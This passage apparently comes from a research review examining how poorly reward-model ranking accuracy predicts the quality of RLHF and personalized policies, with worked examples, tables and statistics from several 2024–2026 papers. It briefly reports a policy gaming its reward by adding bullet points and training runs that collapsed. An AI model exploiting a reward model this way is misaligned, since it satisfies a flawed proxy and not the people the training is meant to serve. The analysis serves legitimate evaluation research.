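*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why reward-model accuracy predicts so little. Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad, but the paper shows theoretically that some errors have almost no effect on training and others speed it up.

In the simplest version of their model, training changes a response's logit, the number that determines its probability, at a rate of π(y) × (r(y) − V). Here π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.62. The mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, and the best response's at 0.01 × 1.62 ≈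 0.016. The policy quickly shifts probability to the mediocre response and can keep favoring it for a long time.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, that response no longer becomes more likely, and the policy moves straight toward the best one. The same error would lower the reward model's score on a ranking test whenever the mediocre response was compared with a bad one. Whether an error helps or hurts depends on which responses the policy already tends to write, which an ordinary ranking test doesn't measure.

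Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They devised a version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm, and it usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did. But its rank correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They measured success mainly with another reward model, which is a weaker check than an answer key, though they saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the responses.

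### More evidence from 2026

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe failure with generative reward models, which write a justification before choosing the better response. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within a point of each other on three ranking tests. Lai and colleagues used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on the downstream tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

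Lai and colleagues traced the difference to the models' justifications for their choices. On one ranking test, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a faulty reason, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. One such reason was preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. A policy trained against judgments like this can earn reward by adding bullet points.

In one case from the same paper, a reward model's ranking score improved but the policy trained with it was slightly worse. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model to choose the correct response raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained with it averaged 57.6 on eight downstream tests, compared with 58.1 when the original reward model was used. The new policy also scored 6.5 points lower on the 2025 AIME, a high-school math competition.

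Across all of Lai and colleagues' reward models, accuracy on the three ranking tests correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' average downstream score. Counting a choice as correct only if its justification was also sound raised the correlations above 0.92. The result is promising, but it comes from a small number of reward models, several of which the researchers had trained specifically to give sound justifications.

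*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also found that higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better Arena-Hard results. The policy's responses grew longer when it was trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Probing Preference Representations*. They trained ten reward models, used each for PPO, and found correlations above 0.8 between test scores and policy results on all six qualities they measured, including helpfulness and harmlessness. However, their test trains a small classifier on the reward model's internal representation of a response and checks whether the classifier can recognize, for example, a harmful one, instead of checking how the reward model ranks pairs. The ten reward models also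 differed mainly in size and in how much preference data they had seen, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, so they probably varied more in quality than a set of leading reward models would. The study suggests that better tests of reward models are possible, but it doesn't show that ranking accuracy predicts policy results.

### Why an outside measure was necessary

In general RLHF, ranking accuracy identifies very bad reward models and predicts best-of-N results fairly well, but it does little to predict which of several good reward models will produce the best policy through reinforcement learning. Rezk and colleagues' complaint that the field trusts reward-model accuracy too much therefore applies beyond personalization.

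In general RLHF, researchers could discover the problem because they could score policies independently of the reward models under test. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the two reward models had nearly equal ranking scores and both reward curves went up, so researchers needed the downstream benchmarks to distinguish the policy that collapsed from the one that improved.

Frick and colleagues showed that Arena votes can serve as the outside measure in place of an answer key, though they needed about 2,000 comparisons per model, pooled from many visitors. Researchers have started to apply the same design to individual users, as in *Personalized RewardBench*, but no single user will cast 2,000 votes on each of nine policies.

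## Why one person's preferences have no ready answer key

MMLU and GSM8K can be scored with an answer key instead of votes because the right answer to a physics or arithmetic question doesn't depend on who asked it. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025) contrasts mathematics, which has an objective ground truth, with users' preferences, which are subjective.

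On a test with a shared key, a policy f answers N questions and gets the score

> (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = aᵢ]

where xᵢ is a question, aᵢ is its recorded answer, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For personalized alignment, Rezk and colleagues define one user's score as the average similarity between the policy's output and that user's own target text. Averaging over K users gives

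> (1/K) Σₖ (1/Mₖ) Σⱼ S(f(xₖⱼ, k), yₖⱼ)

where user k has supplied Mₖ prompts, yₖⱼ is that user's target for prompt j, and S measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

The recorded answer in the first formula has no k because it is the same for every user. To use the second formula, researchers need a separate target from every user for every prompt, and they have to decide what counts as similar to that target. The argument that they can't do this as cheaply or reliably as for MMLU depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

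### Some prompts need no personal key

One recorded answer would serve every user if they all wanted the same response to a prompt, and for some requests they nearly do. When experts compared pairs of research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), they agreed more on questions about law than on questions about the arts or daily life. Even in *Personalized RewardBench*, where the better response in each pair depends on the user's individual needs, reward models with no information about the user did better than chance. The paper attributes this to a partial overlap between personal and general preferences.

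A policy can therefore score well on a personal benchmark without personalizing anything. Suppose two users choose between responses A and B on four prompts and disagree on two of them:

| Prompt | First user prefers | Second user prefers | Policy that ignores the user gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | B | A |
| 4 | B | A | A |

The policy matches each user on three prompts out of four, so it scores 75%. A perfect personalized policy gives both users what they prefer every time and scores 100%. Personalization can therefore add at most 25 percentage points, and a method that scores 80% has captured only a fifth of that improvement.

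### How often people repeat their own choices

The perfect policy's score of 100% assumes that people always choose the same way. Suppose instead that each user repeats an earlier choice only 90% of the time, and that researchers score both policies against the repeated choices. The perfect policy gives users what they chose before, so it now scores 90%. The policy that ignores the user also scores 90% on the first two prompts. On the other two, it scores 90% for one user and 10% for the other, which averages 50%. Its overall score is 70%, so the gap available for detecting personalization shrinks from 25 points to 20.

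In general, the gap is (d/2)(2r − 1), where d is the share of prompts on which the two users disagree and r is the rate at which they repeat their choices. The gap is zero when r is 50%, because their choices are then no more consistent than coin tosses.

The 90% in this example is a noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect predictor could reach. Researchers who build recommender systems call the same limit the magic barrier. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) studied the noise in users' ratings, which arises because a person may rate the same item differently on different occasions. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) adds that the barrier is uncertain, because researchers estimate it from the same unreliable ratings. Two systems that both score close to the barrier may be impossible to tell apart.

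*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly measures how consistently people choose between language model responses. Participants compared two responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

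With a repeat rate of 68%, the perfect policy in the two-user example would score 68%, and the policy that ignores the user would score 59%. This 9-point gap is much harder to detect. For the gap to be twice its standard error, researchers would need about 12 comparisons if users never changed their minds, 21 at a repeat rate of 90%, and 120 at 68%.

The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher than the repeat rate, because the first choice is noisy too. Suppose a user leans toward one response in every pair and picks it with probability q each time. Two choices then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 68% when q is 80%. A predictor that knew the user's leanings would be right 80% of the time. If the user is certain about some pairs and indifferent about the rest, the same 68% repeat rate implies a ceiling of 68%. The observed rate is thus compatible with a ceiling from 68% to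 80%. With only 75 comparisons, the repeat rate also has a standard error of at least 5 points. Switches to "about the same" counted as changes, which lowers the rate.

### A ceiling measured on a thousand people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured the baseline and the retest rate on the same people. They gave a language model information about each of 1,052 US adults and had it predict that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

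| How the answer was predicted | Matches with the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given a two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

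A score of 72.8% is better than it looks against a maximum of 100%, because it covers two thirds of the distance between the score from always guessing the most common answer and the person's own score on a retest. A model given only someone's age, race and politics covers almost none of that distance, so it does little better than one given no information about them.

The retest also shows that the differences between participants weren't just noise, because people's own earlier answers predicted their later ones better than the most common answer did. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't provide this comparison, because each participant judged responses to different queries. Park and colleagues' figures concern survey answers, so they don't establish how much people differ over chatbot responses.

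*Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports an average retest accuracy of 81.7% over 17 tasks, nearly all of them behavioural experiments. The figure includes partial credit for close answers on numerical scales, so it isn't strictly a repeat rate. Still, it suggests that a ceiling well below 100% is normal for questions about people's attitudes and choices.

### Whether there is a preference to record

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent ratings sometimes reflect no real preference, whereas a ceiling treats inconsistency as noise around one. They looked at PRISM, one of the datasets Rezk and colleagues used, in which some annotators had rated an identical exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user typed "Hello" and the model greeted them and offered help.

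Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 repeats in which the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, meaning the content gave the annotator no real basis for a preference, and 14 to constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rating may depend on which thought comes first.

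These 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common inconsistency is. In the wider set of identical and nearly identical exchanges, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in about one pair in five. The classification is still useful to anyone writing a personal answer key. A greeting should probably not be in the test. For the role-model question, researchers could ask the same person several times and record how often they favour each response. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this frequency as a legitimate measure of a weak preference.

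An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) also suggests that people partly build their preferences while answering. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants did not object in 91% of those cases, and some wrote confident reasons for a choice they had never made. This is a reason to distrust explanations as a substitute for repeated choices. It doesn't prove that participants would have chosen differently a second time, and some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it.

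### Few comparisons from each user

In Rezk and colleagues' datasets, each person supplies little data. Users in the training part of PRISM average 22 comparisons each, and new users average 14.5. The average in Pref-LaMP is about 49. TLDR has 100 comparisons for each new user, but only 31 such users. A score of around 70% on 15 comparisons has a standard error of about 12 points, which is larger than the 9-point gap in the two-user example at a 68% repeat rate.

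With only a handful of comparisons per person, it is very hard to tell whether personalization worked for a particular user. This is much less of a problem for a benchmark, which only has to compare methods on average. The 139 new users in PRISM supply about 2,000 comparisons in total, more than the number of questions in GSM8K's test set. Researchers need some of these to adapt the policy, but even half would be enough to detect a gap of several points. However, an average can hide the fact that a method helps most users but makes things worse for a few, and a handful of comparisons per person won't identify those few.

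*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) proposes filling gaps in a user's preference data with data from similar users, as recommender systems do. This is a sensible way to train a policy but a poor way to extend an answer key, because preferences inferred from other people are predictions and may be wrong. Scoring policies against them would favour methods that make predictions in the same way.

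### Many responses would do

Each GSM8K problem has one correct number as its answer, but a request for a poem or travel advice has many good answers, and users may differ over which is best. Zollo and colleagues collected eight responses from leading models to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts, choosing strong models so that no response would be obviously worse than the others. They then simulated 1,000 users by mixing the scores of ten reward models in different proportions. On roughly 60% of the test prompts, at least five of the eight responses were each the favourite of at least one simulated user. The simulated users agreed more on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where".

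Zollo and colleagues don't claim that these simulated users are realistic, and a different way of mixing the reward models would give a different percentage. The result shows that reward models differ widely in which responses they score highly, which makes it plausible that people's preferences differ widely too.

An answer key with a single target text is unreliable when many answers would be good. A policy might write something the user would like just as much as the target text and get a low similarity score because the wording or ideas differ. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* makes this criticism of automatic similarity measures, including those that compare meaning instead of words.

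One way to create an answer key is to show the user two fixed responses and record which one they prefer. Each user and prompt then has one correct option, and a program can do the scoring. But the policy has to rank two existing responses instead of writing one. Reward-model accuracy is the same kind of test, and in general RLHF such tests were poor at choosing among good reward models for reinforcement learning.

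### Preferences that depend on the occasion

Guan and colleagues express a user's judgment of a response as a sum over qualities such as length and technical detail. Each term is the user's attitude toward a quality, from −1 to 1, multiplied by the response's rating for that quality. Suppose a user has an attitude of 0.8 toward technical detail and −0.5 toward length. A long, technical response rated 1 for both scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the same user is chatting casually and their attitude toward technical detail drops to −0.2, the same response scores −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7. Guan and colleagues point out that attitudes can shift like this, but most studies assume they are constant because the alternative is complicated to implement. *P-GenRM* similarly criticizes existing personalized reward models for reducing preferences that vary by situation to a small, fixed set of principles.

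*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some evidence that context matters. When the model was told to use stored facts about the user where relevant, participants preferred its response in 38.7% of comparisons and the response written without those facts in 41.9%. When it was encouraged to bring in personal context whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers picked queries on which the stored facts made a large difference, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. Even so, true facts about the user often didn't improve the answer to the question.

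A benchmark could handle this by recording the situation along with each target and collecting new targets periodically. Public tests of knowledge also need replacing, but for personal preferences, every additional situation requires its own comparisons from people who have supplied only 15 or 50 in total. It is unclear how often the targets would need replacing, because retests after three days or two weeks mostly pick up noise and come too soon to measure slow changes in taste.

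### Judging on someone else's behalf

*Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025), a survey, holds that only the target user can accurately tell whether a text fits their preferences. *ExPerT* (2025) adds that researchers can't realistically bring the same people back for every new study. MMLU avoids this problem because its question writers don't have to be present when researchers test a new model. With free text, each new model produces responses the user has never seen, and someone else has to judge them if the user isn't available. *ExPerT* proposes replacing the judge with a reference text, by comparing the responses with something the user wrote.

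Other research suggests that outsiders can do better than these statements imply. In *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023), a language model had to tell a user's own text from one that an older model, T5 XXL, had generated for that user. It was right 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for trained human annotators. However, a judge could succeed by recognizing machine-written text, without knowing anything about the user. The test also measures how someone writes, which may not be how they want a chatbot to write to them.

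*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested outside judges against users' own choices. A language model given the stored facts about a user correctly predicted 59.6% of their clear preferences, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. A model trained on other participants' judgments reached 72.8%. People repeated their own strong preferences 73.9% of the time, so the trained model did almost as well as asking the user again.

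The trained model applied the same weights to everyone. It had learned which uses of personal information people tend to like, such as drawing on relevant facts without making unwarranted assumptions, rather than any one participant's tastes. The result still weakens the claim that only the user can judge, at least for choices that depend on widely shared standards. It gives less support to outside judgments where users differ.

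### What a program can check

These difficulties are small for explicit constraints. If a user is vegetarian, a recipe with bacon is wrong. If a user needs a table with three columns, a program can count the columns. Outsiders can also judge such cases reliably. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators considered whether a stated preference applied in each of 400 situations and agreed on 99.25% of them. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025), a language model and a majority of four human raters judged whether 200 responses followed a stated preference. Their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several benchmarks rely on checks of this kind.

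An answer key is possible here because the question includes the relevant fact about the user. Some answers to "Suggest a dinner for a vegetarian" are wrong no matter who asks, so two users who state the same constraint can share a key. The noise ceiling is also likely to be high, since someone with a nut allergy will reject peanut sauce every time. *PairPref* suggests that people can agree on when a stated preference is relevant, which solves part of the problem with context.

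A personal preference can have an answer key when the user has stated it and a response either satisfies it or doesn't. Many of the failures that would annoy or harm someone most, such as ignoring an allergy, involve preferences of this kind.

A constraint check doesn't cover preferences that users have never put into words, or those that are a matter of degree. A user who asks for short answers may be happy with 150 words about a mortgage but find 80 words about the weather too long. The check also doesn't help to choose among responses that satisfy the constraint. Eight vegetarian recipes would all pass, even if the user would never cook six of them. *PairPref*'s annotators agreed less consistently about the quality of the candidate replies than about whether a preference applied.

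## Whether personalized reward models produce personalized policies

When users haven't stated a preference, a system has to infer it, usually from their past choices between responses. A personalized reward model that infers preferences well helps users only if it moves the policy's responses toward what they prefer.

### A few numbers for each user

Personalized reward models differ in how they combine the part shared by all users with the few numbers fitted to each one. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed one of the simplest versions. Their shared model gives each response several scores instead of one, and the personal reward is a weighted average of those scores:

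> rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂R₂(x, y) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and w is the set of weights for user i, which add up to 1. Suppose the first score rises with detail and the second with brevity, so that a long answer scores 3 and 0 while a short one scores 1 and 2. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the long answer gets 2.4 and the short one 1.2. With the weights reversed, the long answer gets 0.6 and the short one 1.8. In practice the shared scores may not match qualities we have names for, such as detail or brevity, because training finds the scores that best explain people's choices.

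Three other designs calculate a user's reward differently. In one version of *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each user is a point in space, blended from a few shared prototype points, and a response scores higher the closer it lies to the user's point. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), which uses a network to compress a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers. The reward model takes this list as input along with the response. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) introduces PReF, which weights shared features much as LoRe does, but the original version scores two responses together. Rezk and colleagues rewrote it to score one response at a time, because a reward model can't guide a policy otherwise.

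### Guiding the policy one token at a time

The version of reward-guided decoding that Rezk and colleagues used comes from Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*. It picks the candidate token v with the highest

> score(v) = log π(v | x, y₍<t₎) + λ · r(v | x, y₍<t₎)

where y₍<t₎ is the text so far, π is the policy's probability for v, r is the reward for adding v, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

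Suppose the policy gives "Overall" a probability of 50% and "Briefly" 30%, and the user's reward model assigns them rewards of 0.2 and 1.0. With λ = 1, "Overall" scores −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 and "Briefly" scores −1.20 + 1.0 = −0.20, so the response begins with "Briefly". With λ = 0.5, the scores are −0.59 and −0.70, so it begins with "Overall".

Most reward models learn from complete responses, but they have to score partial ones when they guide generation token by token. After one word, there is hardly anything to judge. A reward model could therefore rank complete responses well and still score candidate next tokens poorly.

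Khanov and colleagues reported that their method raised the average reward by 19.56%, and that GPT-4 rated the guided responses at least as good as the baseline's in 64.33% of comparisons. Rezk and colleagues point out that reward evaluations of this kind use the same reward model to guide the text and to score it, so over-optimization would look like success. GPT-4's ratings don't have this problem, but they measure general quality, not whether a response suits a particular user.

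### Reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy

Over a user's n held-out pairs, reward-model accuracy is

> (1/n) Σ 1[r(y_w | x) > r(y_l | x)]

Here y_w is the response the user chose and y_l is the one they rejected. Rezk and colleagues introduced policy accuracy, which replaces r with the score that steers generation, added up over every token of the response:

> s(y | x) = Σₜ [log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) + λ · r(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]

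To measure policy accuracy, the program scores two existing responses and checks which gets the higher total. Despite the metric's name, the policy doesn't write anything new. This test is closer to real use than reward-model accuracy because it includes the policy's probabilities and makes the reward model score partial responses. But as Rezk and colleagues acknowledge, a method could rank the two responses correctly and still write something the user dislikes.

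The formula for policy accuracy also sums token scores without dividing by response length. Log-probabilities are negative, so every extra token lowers the policy's part of the total, while extra tokens with positive rewards raise the reward part. Length alone can therefore decide some comparisons. Rezk and colleagues used the per-token average for the unguided policy, so the guided and unguided figures aren't strictly comparable.

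### TLDR, where one method works

TLDR is a set of Reddit posts, each with pairs of summaries. Chen and colleagues used a version in which a majority group prefers the longer summary and a minority prefers the shorter one. Rezk and colleagues may have used the same version, since they describe the preferences in theirs as binary and stylistic. If so, personalization only requires finding out which of two groups a user belongs to, and 100 comparisons per new user are plenty for that.

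Rezk and colleagues combined each reward model with policies of three sizes. In the table, MPU fits a separate small network to each user, and GenARM is a non-personalized reward model designed to score text token by token. The table omits two variants.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | 360M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | not supported | not supported | not supported |
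| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 55.1% |
| Non-personal reward model | 73.7% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 53.1% | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| Policy with no reward model | – | 62.0% | 61.6% | 64.6% |

LoRe's policy accuracy is nearly as high as its reward-model accuracy, so reward-guided decoding can make a policy follow a personal preference, at least a simple one. MPU's reward model is only 6 points less accurate than LoRe's, but its policy accuracy is close to chance. GenARM's reward model is 23 points less accurate than MPU's, yet GenARM has higher policy accuracy with all three policies. Only LoRe clearly improves on the policy without a reward model.

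Rezk and colleagues summarize the relationship with Kendall's τ, the share of method pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. τ was 0.31 for the smallest policy and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger two. At a τ of 0.08, choosing the method with the higher reward-model accuracy gives the better of two methods about 54% of the time.

These correlations are based on only eight methods, so τ would have to reach about 0.64 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and a low τ doesn't establish that the true correlation is low. For the largest policy, the Pearson correlation is 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. MPU's collapse is more convincing evidence than the correlations, because a developer who trusted its reward-model accuracy would have deployed a method that does worse than no personalization.

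### PRISM, where the non-personal model wins

New users supply far fewer comparisons in PRISM than in TLDR. On PRISM, the non-personal reward model, trained on everyone's pooled choices, beat every personalized one. The policies ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Accuracy, one comparison per user | Accuracy, full test split | Policy accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
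| Non-personal | 77.9% | 64.5% | 64.5% at every size |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% | 57.3–59.2% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% | not supported |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% | 63.8–66.4% |
| LoRe, alternating training | 67.2% | 60.3% | 56.6–58.5% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% | 56.8–57.6% |
| MPU | 52.8% | 49.7% | 57.6–60.4% |

The first column contains the paper's main results, for which Rezk and colleagues used one test comparison from each of the 139 new users because measuring policy accuracy takes a lot of compute. With that sample, the non-personal model's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. On the full split, which appears in the appendix, every reward model did worse, and the non-personal one lost more than 13 points. A drop of nearly four standard errors is unlikely to be chance, so the selected comparisons were probably easier than the rest. The non-personal model still came first on the full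 split, but its lead over PReF shrank from 3.6 points to 1.8.

The main text also misreports some of these numbers. It presents reward-model accuracies (77.9% against 52.8–74.3%) as policy accuracies. It then credits VPL with the highest policy accuracy and calls this a complete reversal of the ranking. In the raw results, the non-personal model scored 64.51% with all four policies. VPL scored higher with the two smaller policies (66.43% and 65.71%) and lower with the two larger ones (64.03% and 63.79%). The two methods are tied, since one comparison out of 139 is worth 0.72 points and even the largest gap amounts to fewer than three comparisons.

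Even a tie supports part of the argument, because VPL's reward model was almost 10 points less accurate. PReF had the second-best reward model, but its policy accuracy was at least 5 points below the non-personal model's. Kendall's τ on PRISM, also calculated from eight methods, was between 0.17 and 0.29. Recalculating τ from the averages in the paper gives 0.14 to 0.43 on PRISM and −0.14 to 0.21 on TLDR. The published values may differ because they use individual training runs, but every τ given here is below 0.64.

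The non-personal model's policy accuracy is exactly 64.51% for all four policies, although the largest has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. (Its reward-model accuracy on the full split happens to be the same number.) If the policy's probabilities had much influence on the ranking, a better policy should have changed the result. Either the reward or the length of the responses probably decides nearly every comparison. LoRe's constant 81% on TLDR also suggests this. Policy accuracy may therefore measure how well a reward model scores fragments more than how good the policy is.

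### When knowing the user helps

Two other papers also report a non-personal reward model beating several personalized ones, as Rezk and colleagues found on PRISM. *P-GenRM* compares 8-billion-parameter reward models on a filtered version of PRISM. An ordinary reward model fine-tuned on pooled choices scored 63.3%, while VPL, PAL and a third personalized method scored between 56.7% and 58.3%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) used Zollo and colleagues' simulated users. When those users were most diverse, the pooled model scored 90.4%, while VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF scored between 86.6% and 89.0%.

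Each of these papers also introduces a personalized method that beats the pooled model. P-GenRM reached 65.3% on PRISM. The new method for simulated users reached 95.3%, a gain of almost 5 points, which shrank to about 2 when the simulated users had similar tastes. Personalized reward models can therefore outperform pooled ones, but researchers should test each new method against a well-trained pooled model, not just against other personalized methods.

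PReF's original evaluation appears to contradict the PRISM result. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that, with fewer than ten answers from a user, PReF predicts preferences 10–15% better than a non-personal reward model. But Rezk and colleagues found that the paper's version of PRISM replaces the original participants' choices with those of GPT-4o-mini, which simulated 50 users for each of 1,809 response pairs. PReF needs many users to judge the same pairs, which rarely happens in the real data.

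Some of the failures in Rezk and colleagues' tables may come from their reimplementations rather than from the underlying ideas. One version of LoRe originally started from a strong public reward model, but Rezk and colleagues trained theirs without it. They also note that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its published PRISM results because of a known data preparation problem.

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a more general reason why results vary so much, which is that users disagree more in some datasets than in others. They compared eight methods on three datasets. Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset built from opposing preferences, where users disagreed on every pair. For TLDR, they used labels from five real annotators. A majority vote matched each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time, and all but one of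 the methods performed about equally well.

TLDR can thus support opposite conclusions depending on the labels. A method can gain a lot by identifying the user's group if the labels follow two opposed rules about length, but there was little left to gain from personalization when the labels were real annotators' choices.

### A benchmark built from personal rubrics

The ranking test *Personalized RewardBench* uses questions that people posted online and rubrics of what each person wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers of up to 100 words to each question. The prompts listed the rubric's points as things to include in one answer and things to avoid in the other. The test has 2,830 such pairs.

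One question came from a PhD student who was bored with their research and wondered whether to tell their supervisor. The rubric included communication with the supervisor and the effect on productivity. The preferred answer recommended a frank conversation and a change of method. The rejected answer suggested moving the research toward the student's interest in computing, which is reasonable advice but hardly covers what to do about the supervisor.

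Human annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. Preferred answers averaged about 4.9 for meeting the rubric and rejected ones about 1.5. Scores for general quality were much closer but not equal. On questions about society and culture, for example, preferred answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and rejected ones 4.30. A reward model could therefore get some pairs right by recognizing general quality alone.

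The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions. The same model wrote the answers, which may have helped it. When the researchers gave it the rubrics, its accuracy rose to between 97.78% and 99.09%, depending on the subject. A judge that knows what the person wanted can therefore easily tell the two answers in each pair apart.

In the main evaluation, the reward models had no information about the person who asked. The paper presents the 75.94% as evidence that reward models struggle with personalization, but the score is better understood as a baseline that shows how well they can do using general taste alone.

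The researchers also added each person's earlier posts to the prompt, which made the general reward models less accurate. When they instead trained a separate model to predict the rubric from those posts and gave the reward models its predictions, this usually recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the baseline. The posts therefore contained useful information that the reward models couldn't use in raw form.

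### Six reward models and one large exception

*Personalized RewardBench* reports a strong correlation between its scores and policy quality, based on six general reward models and a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In one experiment, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses. In another, the researchers used each reward model to train the policy with PPO. A larger language model then judged how well the responses covered each person's rubric.

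The table averages the benchmark accuracies over the three subject areas and ranks each column, with 1 as the best.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-N score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.2261 (1) | 0.3332 (1) |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.1871 (5) | 0.1419 (4) |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.1904 (3) | 0.1653 (3) |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.1895 (4) | 0.0933 (5) |
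| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.1793 (6) | 0.0768 (6) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.2193 (2) | 0.3287 (2) |

InternLM2-1.8B ranks last on the benchmark, scoring only slightly better than guessing, but it produced the second-best responses in both experiments. A developer choosing among these models by benchmark score would have rejected it first.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For best-of-N, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/210 ≈ 0.26. For PPO, they add up to 22, which gives 0.37. Both values match the paper's. InternLM2-1.8B alone contributes 16 to each sum. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 for best-of-N and 0.90 for PPO.

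With six models, a rank correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level. If the two rankings were unrelated, correlations at least as far from zero as these would occur about 66% and 50% of the time. The experiment can't show whether the benchmark predicts policy quality, since one model makes the difference between a weak correlation and a strong one.

The researchers defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy comes from roughly 800 to 1,100 pairs per subject, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points. This makes each model's benchmark score fairly precise, but six models are still too few to show whether reward models with higher scores produce better personalized policies.

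The paper's most impressive number is 0.918 for best-of-N on NDCG, a ranking measure that gives most of its weight to the top of the list. The benchmark scored this high largely because it ranked the best reward model first. With six models and the paper's formula, any ranking that does so scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. A random ranking would put the best model first one time in six.

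The PPO scores are also erratic. The policy trained with Skywork 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society and culture. Two of the policies did worse on average than the untrained one, which scored about 0.14. The researchers had set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing kept the policy close to its starting point. Some of the differences may therefore come from training runs that collapsed rather than from how well the reward models captured people's needs.

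All six reward models are general and scored responses without any information about the user. The experiment examines whether a personal ranking test can help choose a general reward model. It does not show whether a personalized reward model leads to a personalized policy.

### Policies trained with a personal reward

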